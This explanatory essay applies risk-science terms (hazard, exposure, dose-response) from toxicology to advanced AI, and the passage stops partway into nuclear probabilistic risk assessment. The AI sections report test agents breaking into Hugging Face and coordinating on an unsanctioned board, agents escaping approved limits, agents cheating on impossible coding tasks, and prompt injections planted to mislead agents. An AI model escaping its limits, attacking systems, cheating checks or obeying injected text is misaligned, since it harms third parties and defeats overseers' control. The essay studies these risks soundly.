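# Hazard, risk and quantitative risk assessment applied to advanced AI

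## What hazard, exposure and risk mean in risk science

Risk science is the study of how likely harm is, how severe it would be and what people can do about it. Its methods come from work on chemicals, nuclear reactors and aircraft. Risk scientists distinguish between "hazard" and "risk", which people use interchangeably in everyday speech. A hazard is a source of potential harm, whether or not anyone is exposed to it. A risk is the likelihood and severity of harm from that hazard under stated conditions. People who argue about the dangers of advanced AI borrow these terms, so a reader who confuses them will misread their warnings and reassurances.

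In an interview repeated in AgroPages' *IARC scientist reaffirms glyphosate's link to cancer*, David Eastmond, a toxicologist at the University of California, Riverside, used sharks to explain the difference between hazard and risk. Sharks in an aquarium tank are a hazard, but they pose little risk to the visitors behind the glass. A surfer near a shark faces both a hazard and a risk. Exposure is the contact between a hazard and what it can harm. For the surfer, it depends on how close they come to the shark, how often, and for how many hours. Vulnerability is how badly an exposed person or system fares from a given exposure. A surfer alone on a remote beach will probably fare worse from the same bite than one with a lifeguard nearby. Harm is the resulting damage, in this case the wound. The shark is equally dangerous in all these cases, but the risk ranges from almost nothing to a great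 deal.

Not all risk scientists accept that definition of risk. LibreTexts' *Risk Assessment*, a teaching text, defines risk as the probability that a hazard will occur under specific exposure conditions, and leaves out severity. Engineers often describe a risk as a set of scenarios, each with a likelihood and a consequence, while the risk scientist Terje Aven uses uncertainty in place of likelihood. An assessor using any of these definitions still has to specify the conditions. For example, quantifying "the risk of sharks" requires stating which people are exposed, in which water and for how long.

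### The four steps of a health risk assessment

The standard procedure for applying these ideas to health comes from the National Research Council's *Risk Assessment in the Federal Government* (1983), usually called the Red Book. Congress had provided for the study while critics were disputing federal decisions on saccharin, asbestos, formaldehyde insulation and other substances. One proposed remedy was to separate the scientists who assess risks from the officials who regulate them. The committee recommended no radical reorganisation. The Council's chairman, Frank Press, wrote in his covering letter that the basic problem was incomplete data, which reorganisation would not fix.

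*The Nature of Risk Assessment*, the National Academies' chapter on method, distinguishes risk assessment from risk management. Risk assessment means working out what harm an exposure may do and how uncertain the answer is. Risk management means choosing what to do about it, which takes value judgements about acceptable risks and reasonable costs. Quantitative risk assessment (QRA) is any method that gives numbers for the likelihood and severity of harm. The chapter also counts qualitative assessments as risk assessment, since numbers are not always feasible. It then divides risk assessment into four steps.

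**Hazard identification** means deciding whether exposure to an agent can cause an increase in a disease or other health condition. Assessors draw on studies of human populations, experiments on animals, short laboratory tests on cells, and comparisons of the agent's molecular structure with those of known poisons. Human studies are the most convincing, but they are hard to do well because the risk is often low, few people have had the exposure, the disease may take decades to appear, and most people are exposed to many chemicals at once. So assessors often ask the easier question of whether the agent causes cancer in test animals. If it does, they usually treat it as a possible danger to people too.

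**Dose-response assessment** estimates how the frequency of harm changes with the dose. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) explains in *NRC Risk Assessment Paradigm* that for a few common air pollutants, such as ozone and carbon monoxide, scientists may have enough health data at the concentrations people breathe. For most toxic chemicals they lack such data and have to extrapolate from high doses to low ones, and often from rats or mice to people. In a typical animal test of the Red Book's time, one group received the highest dose it could tolerate, another received half of that, and a control group received none. High doses make harm easier to detect in a small experiment, but they are far above the doses people encounter in ordinary life.

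A hypothetical example shows how much that gap matters. Suppose that a daily dose of 10 mg of a chemical per kilogram of body weight gives 10% of rats a tumour they would not otherwise have had, and that people respond as rats do. Many curves fit that one result. Here are three, with the extra risk each predicts at lower doses.

| Assumed curve | Extra risk at 10 mg/kg a day | At 5 mg/kg a day | At 0.01 mg/kg a day |
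|---|---|---|---|
| Risk rises in proportion to dose | 10% | 5% | 1 in 10,000 |
| Risk rises with the square of the dose | 10% | 2.5% | 1 in 10 million |
| No risk up to 1 mg/kg, then a straight line | 10% | 4.4% | None |

With 50 rats on the middle dose, the laboratory would expect 2.5, 1.25 or 2.2 extra tumours, depending on the curve. These differences are too small to detect by counting tumours. At the low dose, though, the proportional curve gives a risk a thousand times higher than the squared curve.

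Real experiments have the same limitation. The largest animal study on record in 1983 used 24,000 animals, and its designers aimed only to find the dose that raised tumour incidence by 1%. Regulators were often interested in smaller risks, between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 1,000. The committee therefore told assessors to consider biological plausibility as well as statistical fit, which helped them discard some curves but not others. One open question was whether carcinogens have a threshold, a dose below which they do no harm. Some scientists argued that chemicals which damage genetic material directly (genotoxic ones) probably have none. In the 24,000-animal study, one chemical seemed to have a threshold for bladder tumours, until analysts replotted the results on a finer scale and saw that tumours rose with dose throughout the dose range.

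**Exposure assessment** covers how much of the agent people meet, how often, for how long and by what route. Everyday details can change the result. In the committee's example, a solvent's vapour is far more concentrated when someone uses it in a small, badly ventilated room than when someone uses it outdoors. The committee also included susceptible groups here, such as pregnant women, very young and very old people, and people in poor health. In the terms defined above, these groups differ in vulnerability as well as in exposure. Mixtures further complicate the assessment. For example, cigarette smoke and asbestos together cause much more cancer than the separate data on each would suggest.

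**Risk characterisation** combines the dose-response and exposure results to estimate how much disease to expect, and states the uncertainties. If a million people take in 0.01 mg/kg a day of the invented chemical, the proportional curve gives 100 extra cancers and the squared curve gives 0.1, meaning probably none. The committee held that this last step needs no new scientific knowledge. It does take judgement, because averaging over groups with different sensitivities and exposures can change the estimate.

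### The hazard quotient, and why it is not a probability

For many harms other than cancer, toxicologists assume that a threshold exists and use a shorter calculation. They set a reference dose, a daily intake at which they expect no adverse effect, and divide the actual exposure by it:

hazard quotient = exposure ÷ reference dose

Another invented chemical damages the liver and has a reference dose of 0.1 mg/kg a day. A 60 kg adult who swallows 0.6 mg a day has an exposure of 0.01 mg/kg a day, which divided by the reference dose gives a hazard quotient of 0.1. A 10 kg toddler who swallows 3 mg a day has an exposure of 0.3 mg/kg a day and a quotient of 3. Assessors expect no harm when the quotient is below 1, but harm is possible when it is above 1, so they then have a reason to look more closely.

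These quotients are not probabilities, since the toddler's is 3 and no probability can exceed 1. The adult's 0.1 therefore doesn't mean a 10% chance of liver damage. More importantly, the calculation leaves out the dose-response curve, which is needed to get from a dose to a chance of harm. Two chemicals can easily have the same reference dose of 0.1 mg/kg even if one begins to injure people at 0.2 mg/kg and the other only at 5 mg/kg, because toxicologists build safety margins into reference doses and the true margin varies from chemical to chemical. The toddler would have a quotient of 3 for both chemicals but be in danger only from the first. For the same reason, doubling a quotient need not double the risk. The quotient also leaves out severity, so it can be 3 for a skin rash and 3 for liver failure.

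The European study *Glyphosate and AMPA in Human Urine of HBM4EU Aligned Studies* made this kind of comparison with real data for glyphosate, the world's most widely used weedkiller. It estimated children's daily intake from urine measurements and used the 95th percentile as a reasonable worst case. It then compared that figure with a proposed acceptable daily intake, the equivalent of a reference dose for residues in food, which was also 0.1 mg/kg. The children in the study stayed below this level, so their quotients were under 1.

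The researchers pointed out that if glyphosate causes cancer by damaging genetic material, no level of exposure is safe. There would then be no proper reference dose to divide by, and a quotient under 1 would not rule out a cancer risk. The value of the calculation therefore depends on whether glyphosate causes cancer in this way, a question for hazard identification that agencies have disagreed about for more than a decade.

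### Glyphosate and processed meat

Two bodies linked to the World Health Organization (WHO) reached seemingly contradictory conclusions about glyphosate. In 2015 the International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC), which is part of WHO, classified it as "probably carcinogenic to humans". In May 2016 the Joint Meeting on Pesticide Residues (JMPR), which WHO runs with the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization, concluded that glyphosate was unlikely to pose a cancer risk to people through their diet.

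The two statements can both be true. IARC had carried out hazard identification, which asks whether glyphosate could cause cancer at some level of exposure, while the JMPR had asked about the residues that people eat. WHO called the findings "different, yet complementary", as CHEManager's *UN/WHO Says Glyphosate Unlikely Carcinogen* reported. According to WHO's *Food safety*, new evidence from IARC can lead the JMPR to re-evaluate a pesticide, and WHO planned the 2016 meeting after IARC had classified glyphosate and two other pesticides.

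The JMPR's reasoning, which Country Guide quoted, relied heavily on the dose and route of exposure. The panel found no carcinogenic potential in rodents "at human-relevant doses" and no genetic damage in mammals that had swallowed glyphosate. It also considered studies of people exposed to glyphosate at work, but its conclusion was about exposure through food. NIEHS, the US government's institute for environmental health research, places the highest exposures among manufacturers, professional applicators and farm workers. The panel's reassuring conclusion about food does not automatically extend to these groups.

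This vocabulary removes the logical contradiction but not the whole dispute, because the agencies also disagreed about the hazard, which is what IARC assessed. The European Food Safety Authority's (EFSA's) *Glyphosate* reported that all but one of the experts from EU member states thought that neither the human nor the animal evidence demonstrated that glyphosate causes cancer. IARC also found "strong" evidence of genotoxicity, whereas EFSA's reviewers thought genotoxicity unlikely. In 2022, an EU scientific committee again decided that the evidence did not justify classifying glyphosate as a carcinogen or a mutagen.

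The agencies disagree partly because they read different studies. IARC reviews published research, while the JMPR also used unpublished studies. According to *Critical Review of Glyphosate-Induced Oxidative and Hormonal Testicular Disruption*, likely reasons for the disagreement include the choice between industry-sponsored and independent work, the criteria for including data and the methods of weighing evidence. The use of unpublished company data is contentious. In December 2025 a journal retracted an influential safety review from 2000. The editor's reasons, quoted in Common Dreams' *Journal Finally Retracts Roundup Cancer Study Reliant on Monsanto Research and Ghostwriting*, were that employees of Monsanto, the manufacturer, had apparently helped to write the paper without proper acknowledgement, and that its conclusions on cancer rested solely on unpublished Monsanto studies. Bayer,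 which now owns Monsanto, maintains that the paper disclosed the company's role appropriately.

The human evidence is also inconclusive. A large study of American agricultural workers, published in 2017, found no association between glyphosate and non-Hodgkin lymphoma, the blood cancer at the centre of the argument, but some other studies have found one. *Politicians Say Glyphosate Weedkiller Causes Cancer But Evidence Not Clear-Cut* (2026) reports that Eastmond, who sat on the 2016 panel, called the human, animal and mechanistic studies all "messy" and said that people interpret them differently. In March 2026, a group of 50 physicians, scientists and others read the same literature and declared that glyphosate can cause cancer.

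NIEHS researchers added three preprints on glyphosate in November 2026: a review of the human studies, a review of the animal studies and a synthesis of both. They found positive associations with blood and lymphatic cancers in people, though the studies were inconsistent, and evidence of several kinds of tumour in rodents, as GeekWeek's *Niepokojące ustalenia w sprawie glifosatu* reported. The preprints contained no new experimental data, and the epidemiologist who writes as Health Nerd (2026) argued in *Glyphosate Still Probably Doesn't Cause Cancer* that the existing data do not support much of a link. NIEHS had planned formal hazard assessments with a graded conclusion, but its *Protocol Development* states that the team dropped the grading step. For now, the claim that traces of glyphosate in food cause little or no cancer has better support than any confident claim that heavy exposure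 at work does or does not cause cancer.

Processed meat is a clearer example, because the dispute was never really about the evidence. In October 2015 IARC placed bacon, ham and hot dogs in Group 1, its top category, alongside tobacco and asbestos. *Scientific American* ran a Reuters story on the decision under the headline *Processed Meats Pose Same Cancer Risk as Smoking, Asbestos*. The headline was wrong because IARC's groups rank the strength of the evidence that something can cause cancer, so a large danger and a small one can be in the same group if the evidence for both is equally strong. WHO's *Carcinogenicity of red and processed meat* (2026) states that the groups do not measure how likely cancer is at a given level of exposure.

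IARC estimated that each 50-gram portion of processed meat eaten daily raises the risk of colorectal cancer by 18%, as Country Guide's *Processed meat can cause cancer, red meat probably can* reported. That percentage is relative to the risk a person already has. If, for illustration, 50 people in a group of 1,000 would have developed the disease anyway, a daily portion for everyone would raise the total to 59. Smoking has a much larger effect. The expert interviewed for MPR News' *Processed and red meat could cause cancer* (2015) described its contribution to lung and other cancers as enormous. Processed meat and smoking both belong to Group 1, so the classification alone does not show how much each raises the risk.

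### Regulating by hazard or by risk

Regulators have to decide how many of the four steps to complete before they act. Under hazard-based regulation, an agency restricts or labels a substance because it can cause harm, without first estimating how much harm it will cause. The Red Book committee recognized that an agency might act after hazard identification alone, for policy reasons or because a statute required it. Under risk-based regulation, the agency also estimates exposure and dose-response, and acts if the resulting risk is too high.

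American pesticide law is mainly risk-based. The National Law Review's *EPA Releases Glyphosate Human Health Open Literature Search Document for Public Comment* (2026) explains that before the EPA sets a limit for residues in food, it must find a "reasonable certainty" that total exposure will do no harm. A pesticide can therefore be classed as a likely carcinogen and still be sold. The New Lede's *Even when EPA finds a pesticide cancer risk, agency rarely requires warnings* reports two campaign groups' count of the warnings that result. Of 4,919 labels for products containing an ingredient that the EPA considers a probable or likely carcinogen, 69 (1.4%) carried an EPA cancer warning. California's Proposition 65, a state warning law, is closer to a hazard-based rule, though it exempts exposures that a business can show to be low enough. The campaigners credit it with the only cancer warnings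 that some pesticides carry. They see the EPA's 1.4% as a failure of duty. A defender of risk-based rules could reply that a missing warning is weak evidence of that until someone has checked how much of the chemical users absorb.

The argument for regulating on the basis of risk rather than hazard is that almost anything is hazardous in some amount. Glyphosate is less toxic than table salt in the usual rat test of acute poisoning, and nobody proposes to ban salt because a huge dose harms rats. A regulator who looked only at IARC's groups would treat a ham sandwich and a cigarette alike, and might spend as much effort on the smaller danger as on the larger one. The German risk assessment institute, BfR, describes IARC's classifications as purely hazard-based and not designed as recommendations to governments.

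The argument for acting on hazard alone is that regulators often lack the data that the later steps need. In the table above, changing an assumption that no affordable experiment could test changed the estimated risk by a factor of a thousand. Waiting for human evidence can leave people exposed for years, because cancers can take decades to appear. The Red Book committee did not want society to release new substances "only to discover years later that they were powerful carcinogenic agents". Exposure estimates also go out of date when people find new uses for a product. A company with a stake in the answer may supply much of the data, as the retracted glyphosate review illustrates. A rule that depends only on hazard gives such a company fewer numbers to argue over, although the glyphosate dispute shows that it can still argue over the hazard.

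Risk-based regulation is the better choice when scientists have measured both exposure and response at roughly realistic doses, as they have for ozone. It allows a regulator to tell large dangers from small ones, which a hazard classification cannot do. This advantage shrinks as assumptions replace measurements. For a new substance with no exposure history and no data at low doses, a risk estimate may depend almost entirely on which dose-response curve the analyst chooses. Restricting the substance until better data arrive can then be more defensible, provided that the harm would be serious and people can manage without the substance in the meantime.

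## What counts as a hazard and as exposure when the source is an AI system

A toxicologist assessing a new pesticide looks for the harm it can do, the amount people take in, and the curve that connects the two. In November 2023 the risk scientist Andrew Maynard, of Arizona State University, argued that people who talk about "AI risk" have defined neither the hazard nor exposure to it, and have no function that relates exposure to harm. He also thought that some exposure to AI might reduce risk, and that being an expert in AI does not make someone an expert in risk.

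Maynard had doubted for some time that the chemical model could be extended this far. In the Future of Life Institute's podcast *Balancing the Risks of Future Technologies with Andrew Maynard and Jack Stilgoe* (2017), he explained that exposure turns a chemical's hazard into a probability, and said that this idea stops working well when the uncertainty is very large or the threat is to human existence. Since 2023 he has mostly proposed a broader idea of risk. *Responsible Artificial Intelligence* (Maynard, 2023), his slides for a talk that December, describes risk as a threat to existing or future "value", which can be anything that matters to a person, a company or a community. The slides list "orphan risks", such as loss of agency and effects on later generations, which have no agreed tools or standards. In January 2024 he said that computer scientists had played an outsized part in AI's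 development without adequately understanding its social consequences, as ASU News' *Professor argues for risk-innovation framework in responsible AI advancement* (2024) reported.

Defining risk as a threat to value helps people notice harms that a toxicologist would miss, but it gives them no way to calculate anything. Maynard's point about expertise is also incomplete. The people who build a model are probably the best placed to find out what it can do, which is a large part of hazard identification, even if they are badly placed to estimate who would suffer. His complaint about definitions is somewhat out of date, because several researchers have since proposed definitions of hazard and exposure for AI. But they disagree, and very few have measured how exposure relates to harm.

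### Capability as a source of risk

The most common way to apply this vocabulary to AI is to treat a model's capability as the hazard. If a large language model (a program trained on huge amounts of text to produce text and computer code) can find flaws in a bank's software, it is a source of potential harm even if no attacker can use it. Developers test for such abilities before they release a model, and some tie safeguards to capability thresholds. These tests are the closest AI equivalent to the laboratory stage of a chemical assessment.

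For a model's capability to lead to harm, somebody has to want to cause harm, get access to the model, find a target and get past the target's defences. Suppose a model can write working attack code for an old version of a hospital's database software. If the developer gives the model only to twenty security firms, few attackers can use it. If every hospital has updated its software, the code has no target. A hospital with the old software may lose a day's work if it has good backups, or its records if it has none. The risk therefore varies greatly between these cases, even though the model's capability is the same.

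Attackers fit awkwardly into the scheme. Most chemical assessments deal with people who are exposed to a substance accidentally or routinely, in food or at work, so an assessor can estimate exposure from ordinary habits. Deliberate misuse is more like poisoning, where the poisoner chooses the victim and the dose, so data on millions of ordinary users are a poor guide to what a few determined people will do.

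*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which drew on a workshop with 22 experts, therefore recommends that assessors trace the causal paths from a hazard to a harm instead of relying on capability scores alone. It also favors assessing the whole AI system, including its tools and interfaces. The same model can do much more damage with a web browser and a payment account than it can in a chat window. Capability comparisons are still useful at the start of an assessment. The Society for Risk Analysis' *Artificial Intelligence for Risk Analysis and the Risks of AI* describes a simplified model that compares the abilities an AI takeover would require with those of current language models. A missing ability would block that path, but even if every ability were present, assessors would still need to examine the other conditions.

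An AI system's lack of capability can also be a hazard. *AI-Related Risk* (Zanotti, Chiffi and Schiaffonati, 2024) gives the example of a skin cancer detection system that may be more accurate than a doctor but can still miss a cancer. Improving the model would make it safer in this use, but the same improvement might make it more dangerous if an attacker used it, so hazard does not always increase with capability.

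The range of uses makes hazard identification harder still. Zanotti and his co-authors call language models "multi-hazard" systems because the same model can misdiagnose a patient, make a bad prediction about the stock market, or help someone write malware or disinformation. Its designers cannot list all the uses in advance. Jackson and her colleagues contrast this with nuclear and aerospace engineering, where assessors can specify and bound the ways a system fails. A toxicologist studying a pesticide knows which molecule to test, whereas each new use or tool for a general-purpose model can require assessors to identify the hazards again.

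### A trial of uplift in the laboratory

Language models do well on written biology tests, and people have worried that they would help untrained people do dangerous laboratory work. Uplift is the increase in a person's chance of success, or in expected harm, that comes from using an AI system. In February 2026, Hong and colleagues reported a randomised trial of uplift in which 153 novices attempted a series of laboratory tasks. One group could use language models, while the other relied on the internet. About four people (5.2%) in the group with AI completed the core tasks, compared with about five (6.6%) in the group without it.

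The researchers also pooled the results of the separate tasks in a post hoc analysis, meaning one they chose after the trial. It suggested that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with some hindrance and with a large benefit. For a novice with a 20% chance of completing a task without AI, the central estimate would raise that chance to 28%, with an interval from 15% to 52%.

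This result is good evidence against inferring risk directly from capability. Someone who knew only the models' scores on written biology tests might well have expected a large difference in the laboratory, and the trial did not find one. The result is much weaker evidence that uplift was zero, because so few people in either group finished that the trial could easily have missed a doubling of the completion rate, from 6.6% to about 13%.

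The trial also tested models from mid-2025, and developers have since released more capable ones. Newer models may help more, and novices may get better at using them. Nobody appears to have published a comparable laboratory trial with 2026 models, so an assessor who wants a current figure has to extrapolate from the old one. The result may not apply to people with some training, who could gain more than novices, or less. Success in the laboratory is also only one of the steps between a model's answer and an outbreak.

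### Different meanings of exposure

Zanotti and his co-authors divide risk into hazard, exposure and vulnerability, as researchers on natural disasters do. Exposure is whatever could be harmed, such as the people and buildings that a volcanic eruption would hit. The authors think the definition of risk in the EU's AI Act, which combines the probability and severity of harm, is too coarse for deciding how to reduce a risk. A city cannot prevent an eruption, but it can reduce exposure by refusing building permits near the crater, and vulnerability by building shelters.

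They then compare AI systems on each component. A recommender system, which chooses the videos or products a person sees online, has a low hazard because it does little harm to most individuals, but its exposure is enormous because it reaches almost everyone who uses the large platforms. A social robot in a care home interacts with few people and mostly makes social mistakes, such as misreading an emotion. Its risk comes mainly from the vulnerability of the residents, who are old and may be easy to deceive. Exposure can also extend beyond a system's users, since greenhouse gases from running AI models affect people who have never used one. These ratings are qualitative and open to dispute. Someone who thinks recommender systems seriously damage teenagers, for example, would not call their hazard low.

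MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a survey of more than 270 experts, instead divides vulnerability into exposure and sensitivity. Exposure is the extent to which an organisation's people, operations and assets interact with AI systems or depend on them. Sensitivity is how much the organisation would suffer if the hazard occurred.

Suppose a hospital lets an AI system schedule all its operations, then trains staff to make the schedule by hand if the system fails. Under the definition used by Zanotti and his co-authors, the hospital's exposure stays the same because the number of patients exposed hasn't changed, but the hospital is less vulnerable. Under the MIT definition, its exposure falls because it depends less on AI. Two assessors could therefore agree on all the facts and still give the hospital different exposure ratings. Treating hazard, exposure and vulnerability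 as separate components seems more useful for deciding what to do, because reducing contact and preparing for failure are different jobs, often with different people in charge.

Neither scheme rules out Maynard's suggestion that exposure might reduce risk. Zanotti and his co-authors note that older people and children often have little familiarity with AI, which makes them easier to deceive or manipulate. If that is right, some practice with chatbots could make people less vulnerable to later scams. A hospital's security team might also use a model to find and fix flaws before attackers find them. Vitamin A is a similar case in toxicology, since people need small amounts but large amounts harm them. Such an effect is plausible for AI, but no one has measured how the risk changes with the amount of exposure.

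Developers can limit exposure even when the hazards are unknown. ChatGPT reached a million users in five days, but Zanotti and his co-authors would prefer that new general-purpose systems go to a restricted group first while researchers watch for problems. They admit that small trials can miss large risks. If a system seriously harms one user in 100,000, a trial with 1,000 users has about a 1% chance of producing a case, while a release to a million users would produce about ten. A small trial would also miss harms that arise only when many people act on the same advice, for example by all selling the same shares.

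### When the source of harm seeks contact

Unlike a chemical, an AI agent, which is a model that takes actions through software tools, can act in ways that create exposure nobody planned. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had exchanged messages on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. An exposure estimate based on the planned isolation would have been close to zero.

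It is therefore natural to ask whether anyone can still estimate the hazard and the exposure separately. Bouke (2026), in *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents*, offers a way to try. He divides an agent's run into attempts, and writes the chance that an attempt has an effect outside the approved limits as a product:

chance of an out-of-scope effect = chance that the agent tries × chance that the environment lets it succeed

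If an agent tries to exceed its limits in 2% of attempts, and the environment lets 5% of those tries succeed, the agent exceeds its limits in 0.1% of attempts. Halving either rate halves that figure. The developer can try to reduce the first rate by training the agent differently, and whoever runs the environment can try to reduce the second by tightening permissions.

Bouke warns that this does not separate the agent's contribution from the environment's. How often an agent tries depends on what its environment offers and on whether earlier tries failed, and the chance of success depends on which action the agent chose. From developers' figures, he calculates that agents coordinated outside their limits about 47 times as often on tasks they never solved as on tasks they did solve. A rate of attempts measured on easy tasks would therefore greatly underestimate the rate on impossible ones.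 By contrast, shutting a window makes people breathe in more of a solvent but does not make the solvent more toxic.

The two factors can still be estimated for a stated agent in a stated environment if testers record enough, but at present they rarely do. None of the 102 safety evaluations of agents that Bouke examined reported everything his model requires. In his audit of 22 incidents, the environment had allowed an out-of-scope effect in 20. Incidents are more likely to become public when something has gone wrong outside the test, so this figure does not show that environments are usually more to blame than agents.

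A better example of separate measurement comes from tests in which the agent is the exposed party. *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026) planted misleading cues in the agents' surroundings and recorded whether the text reached them. One kind of cue was an injection, an instruction hidden in material that the agent might read. It reached the agent in 53.4% of 33,814 runs. When it did, the agent made the corresponding error 20.4% of the time, compared with 0.2% when it did not. Weighting these two error rates by how often the injection did and did not reach the agent gives an overall error rate of about 11%.

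That is recognisably an exposure assessment followed by a response assessment. For two other kinds of cue, the error rate without contact was higher, at 7.1% and 4.7%, because an agent can pay the wrong party or write to the wrong application even without seeing the cue. Toxicologists routinely subtract such a baseline, since some untreated rats develop tumours too. But in a feeding study the experimenter decides how much a rat receives, whereas an agent partly decides what it reads, so the runs with contact may differ from the others in more ways than the cue.

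### Reach as exposure

Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, propose a measure of exposure that does not require watching the agent. The authors, who work in the Federal Reserve System, adapt a formula that banks use for loans. A bank multiplies the chance that a borrower defaults, the share of the money it would lose and the amount at stake. For an agent, Nagaraj and Lee write:

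expected harm ≈ probability of a harmful action × severity × blast radius

The blast radius is everything an action can reach, counted in records, accounts, systems or dollars. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026), a design for software that manages agents, similarly multiplies probability, impact and exposure, and defines exposure as the range of assets or people an action affects.

Suppose a shop's agent has a 1% chance per session of sending mistaken refunds to every account it can reach. It can reach 50,000 accounts, and each mistake costs $10. Staff notice in time in 80% of cases and recover the money in 75% of those, so the shop expects to recover 60% and lose $4 per account. The expected harm is 0.01 × $4 × 50,000, or $2,000 a session. If the shop restricts the agent to 5,000 accounts, the figure falls to $200 with no change to the model. The proposal's main attraction is that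 an operator can count accounts and restrict access to them much more easily than it can estimate an agent's intentions.

Reach, however, includes any contact that could happen, whereas exposure usually means contact that does happen. A list of permissions can also leave out some of an agent's reach. Nagaraj and Lee acknowledge that an attacker may activate dormant permissions or gain new ones, so they want assessors to count the reach an agent would have under attack. The agents that broke into Hugging Face had no approved access to its systems. The measure is therefore most reliable for agents that stay within their permissions, which are also the least worrying agents.

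Multiplying three averages can also mislead because a successful attack may make harmful actions more likely, delay their detection and widen the agent's reach, all at once. In Nagaraj and Lee's simulation, the true expected loss was 2.1 times the product of the separate averages. Attacks triggered 3% of all episodes but 98% of the worst 1%. Nagaraj and Lee invented the parameters for illustration, so the numbers do not describe real agents, but multiplying the averages would understate the expected loss wherever the three factors rise together.

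### Risk over many steps

Nagaraj and Lee also need the probability of a harmful action over a whole session. They start from h, the chance of such an action at each step, and call it a hazard. The word has a different meaning here. In statistics, a hazard rate is the chance that an event happens now, given that it has not happened yet, so it describes likelihood and not a source of harm. If h is the same at every step, the chance of getting through one step safely is 1 − h, and the chance of getting through T steps is (1 − h) multiplied by itself T times. The probability of at least one harmful action is therefore:

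P = 1 − (1 − h)^T

If the chance of a harmful error at each step, h, is 1 in 10,000, the chance of at least one is 63% over 10,000 steps and 86% over 20,000. Even an error rate that seems negligible is more likely than not to cause harm if an agent works long enough without review. The number of steps is also a kind of exposure, like how long a worker breathes a vapour.

With constant h, doubling the number of steps T always less than doubles the probability, because it multiplies it by 1 + (1 − h)^T, which is less than 2. Going from 100 steps to 200 raises the probability from 1.00% to 1.98%, and going from 10,000 to 20,000 multiplies it by only 1.37. Nagaraj and Lee are therefore wrong to state that when h is small, doubling the number of steps raises the probability "super-linearly". The probability could grow faster than the number of steps only if h rose during the run, perhaps because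 an agent tries riskier actions after repeated failures, but the formula holds h constant.

It is hard to tell whether h is constant. Researchers have debated the same question about a different event, an agent's failure at a task. Toby Ord, a philosopher, observed in 2025 that the data fitted well with a constant chance of failure for each minute a human would need for the task, which would give every agent a half-life. In 2026 he withdrew this hypothesis and concluded that the failure rate falls as a task goes on. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026), which reviews the debate, objects that data pooled over many tasks cannot settle the question. If some tasks are hard and others easy, agents fail the hard ones early. The remaining runs are mostly on easy tasks, so the average failure rate falls even if the rate within each task is constant. Repeating the same task many times can distinguish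 the two explanations.

The same problem affects estimates of harm. The table shows three hypothetical agents, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance of a harmful action at the first step.

| Assumption | Harm within 100 steps | Within 10,000 steps | Within 20,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant h of 0.0001 in every run | 1.0% | 63% | 86% |
| Same h, with a 0.0009 chance per step of stopping safely | 0.95% | 10% | 10% |
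| h of 0.01 in 1% of runs, and zero in the rest | 0.63% | 1.0% | 1.0% |

A tester who made 1,000 runs of 100 steps would expect about ten harmful runs from either of the first two agents and about six from the third, a difference that chance could easily produce. But over 10,000 steps, the first agent is 63 times as likely as the third to cause harm. Extrapolating from short tests to long deployments poses the same problem that toxicologists face when they extrapolate from high doses to low ones.

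The second row uses Bouke's model, in which a run ends when the agent finishes the task, stops safely or escapes the approved limits, whichever happens first. If the rates of these three outcomes stay constant, the chance of an escape is the escape rate divided by the sum of all three. An agent that readily gives up is therefore safer than its error rate alone would indicate. Bouke cites a benchmark of impossible coding tasks in which the option to abort reduced cheating from 54% to 9%. However, only 26 of the 102 evaluations he audited treated safe stopping as a proper outcome.

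Running many agents increases exposure further. If each has a 0.1% chance of escaping and their runs are independent, the chance that at least one of 1,200 escapes is about 70%. Independence is a strong assumption for copies of one model in a shared environment. Without it, the 0.1% figure implies only that the chance is between 0.1% and 100%. The agents in July were also exchanging messages, which may have changed each agent's own chance of escaping.

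### Harms that build up slowly

All these calculations depend on identifying a step at which something goes wrong, but some harms have no such step. Toxicologists distinguish acute exposure, a single large dose, from chronic exposure, a small dose repeated for months or years. The closest AI counterparts to the harms of chronic exposure are the effects of habitual use, such as addiction to a recommender system, gradual manipulation of what people buy or believe, and loss of skills people no longer practise. Maynard's orphan risks of lost agency and harm to later generations also belong in this group.

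Suppose, for illustration, that doctors who read scans with AI lose 1% of their unaided skill each month. After five years, they would have about 55% of it left. Each month's loss would be too small to report as an incident, and the hospital might not notice the total loss until the AI system failed. In risk science terms, chronic exposure to a useful tool would have made the hospital more vulnerable to an acute failure.

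To measure such an effect, researchers need a comparison group with less exposure, and for some systems that group is disappearing. Almost everyone on the large platforms sees a recommender system's output, and people who avoid the platforms probably differ from the rest in other ways. Zanotti and his co-authors similarly point out that after a technology is introduced, researchers know much more about what happened but may still be unsure what would have happened without it.

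Chronic effects also leave less room for correction. Maynard's slides suggest that trial and error works while the consequences of an innovation arrive slowly compared with the pace of innovation. A slow harm leaves years in which to act, but people can use those years only if they notice the harm early. An incident register will not help them notice it. Early detection would require repeated measurements of the same people, preferably starting before the AI system arrived.

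## How engineers calculate the probability of a rare accident

Severe accidents, unlike slow harms, are easy to count, but the worst kinds may never have happened. Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978) noted in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* that American utilities had by then run their largest reactors for a combined total of about 300 years without a core melting. If the true rate had been 1 in 100 per reactor per year, the chance of such a record would have been only 5%, so the rate was probably lower. But the record could not show whether it was 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 100,000.

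Engineers estimate the probability of a rare accident with probabilistic risk assessment (PRA), which breaks the accident into chains of events and gives each event a probability. Before the core of any large commercial reactor had melted, operators had seen many pumps fail and valves stick. If engineers know how often the parts fail and how the failures combine, they can estimate the frequency of an accident that has never occurred.

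### Scenarios, likelihoods and consequences

Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, proposed that a risk analysis should answer three questions: what can happen, how likely is it, and what are the consequences if it happens? The answers for each scenario form a triplet of the scenario, its probability and the amount of damage, and the risk is the full list of these triplets.

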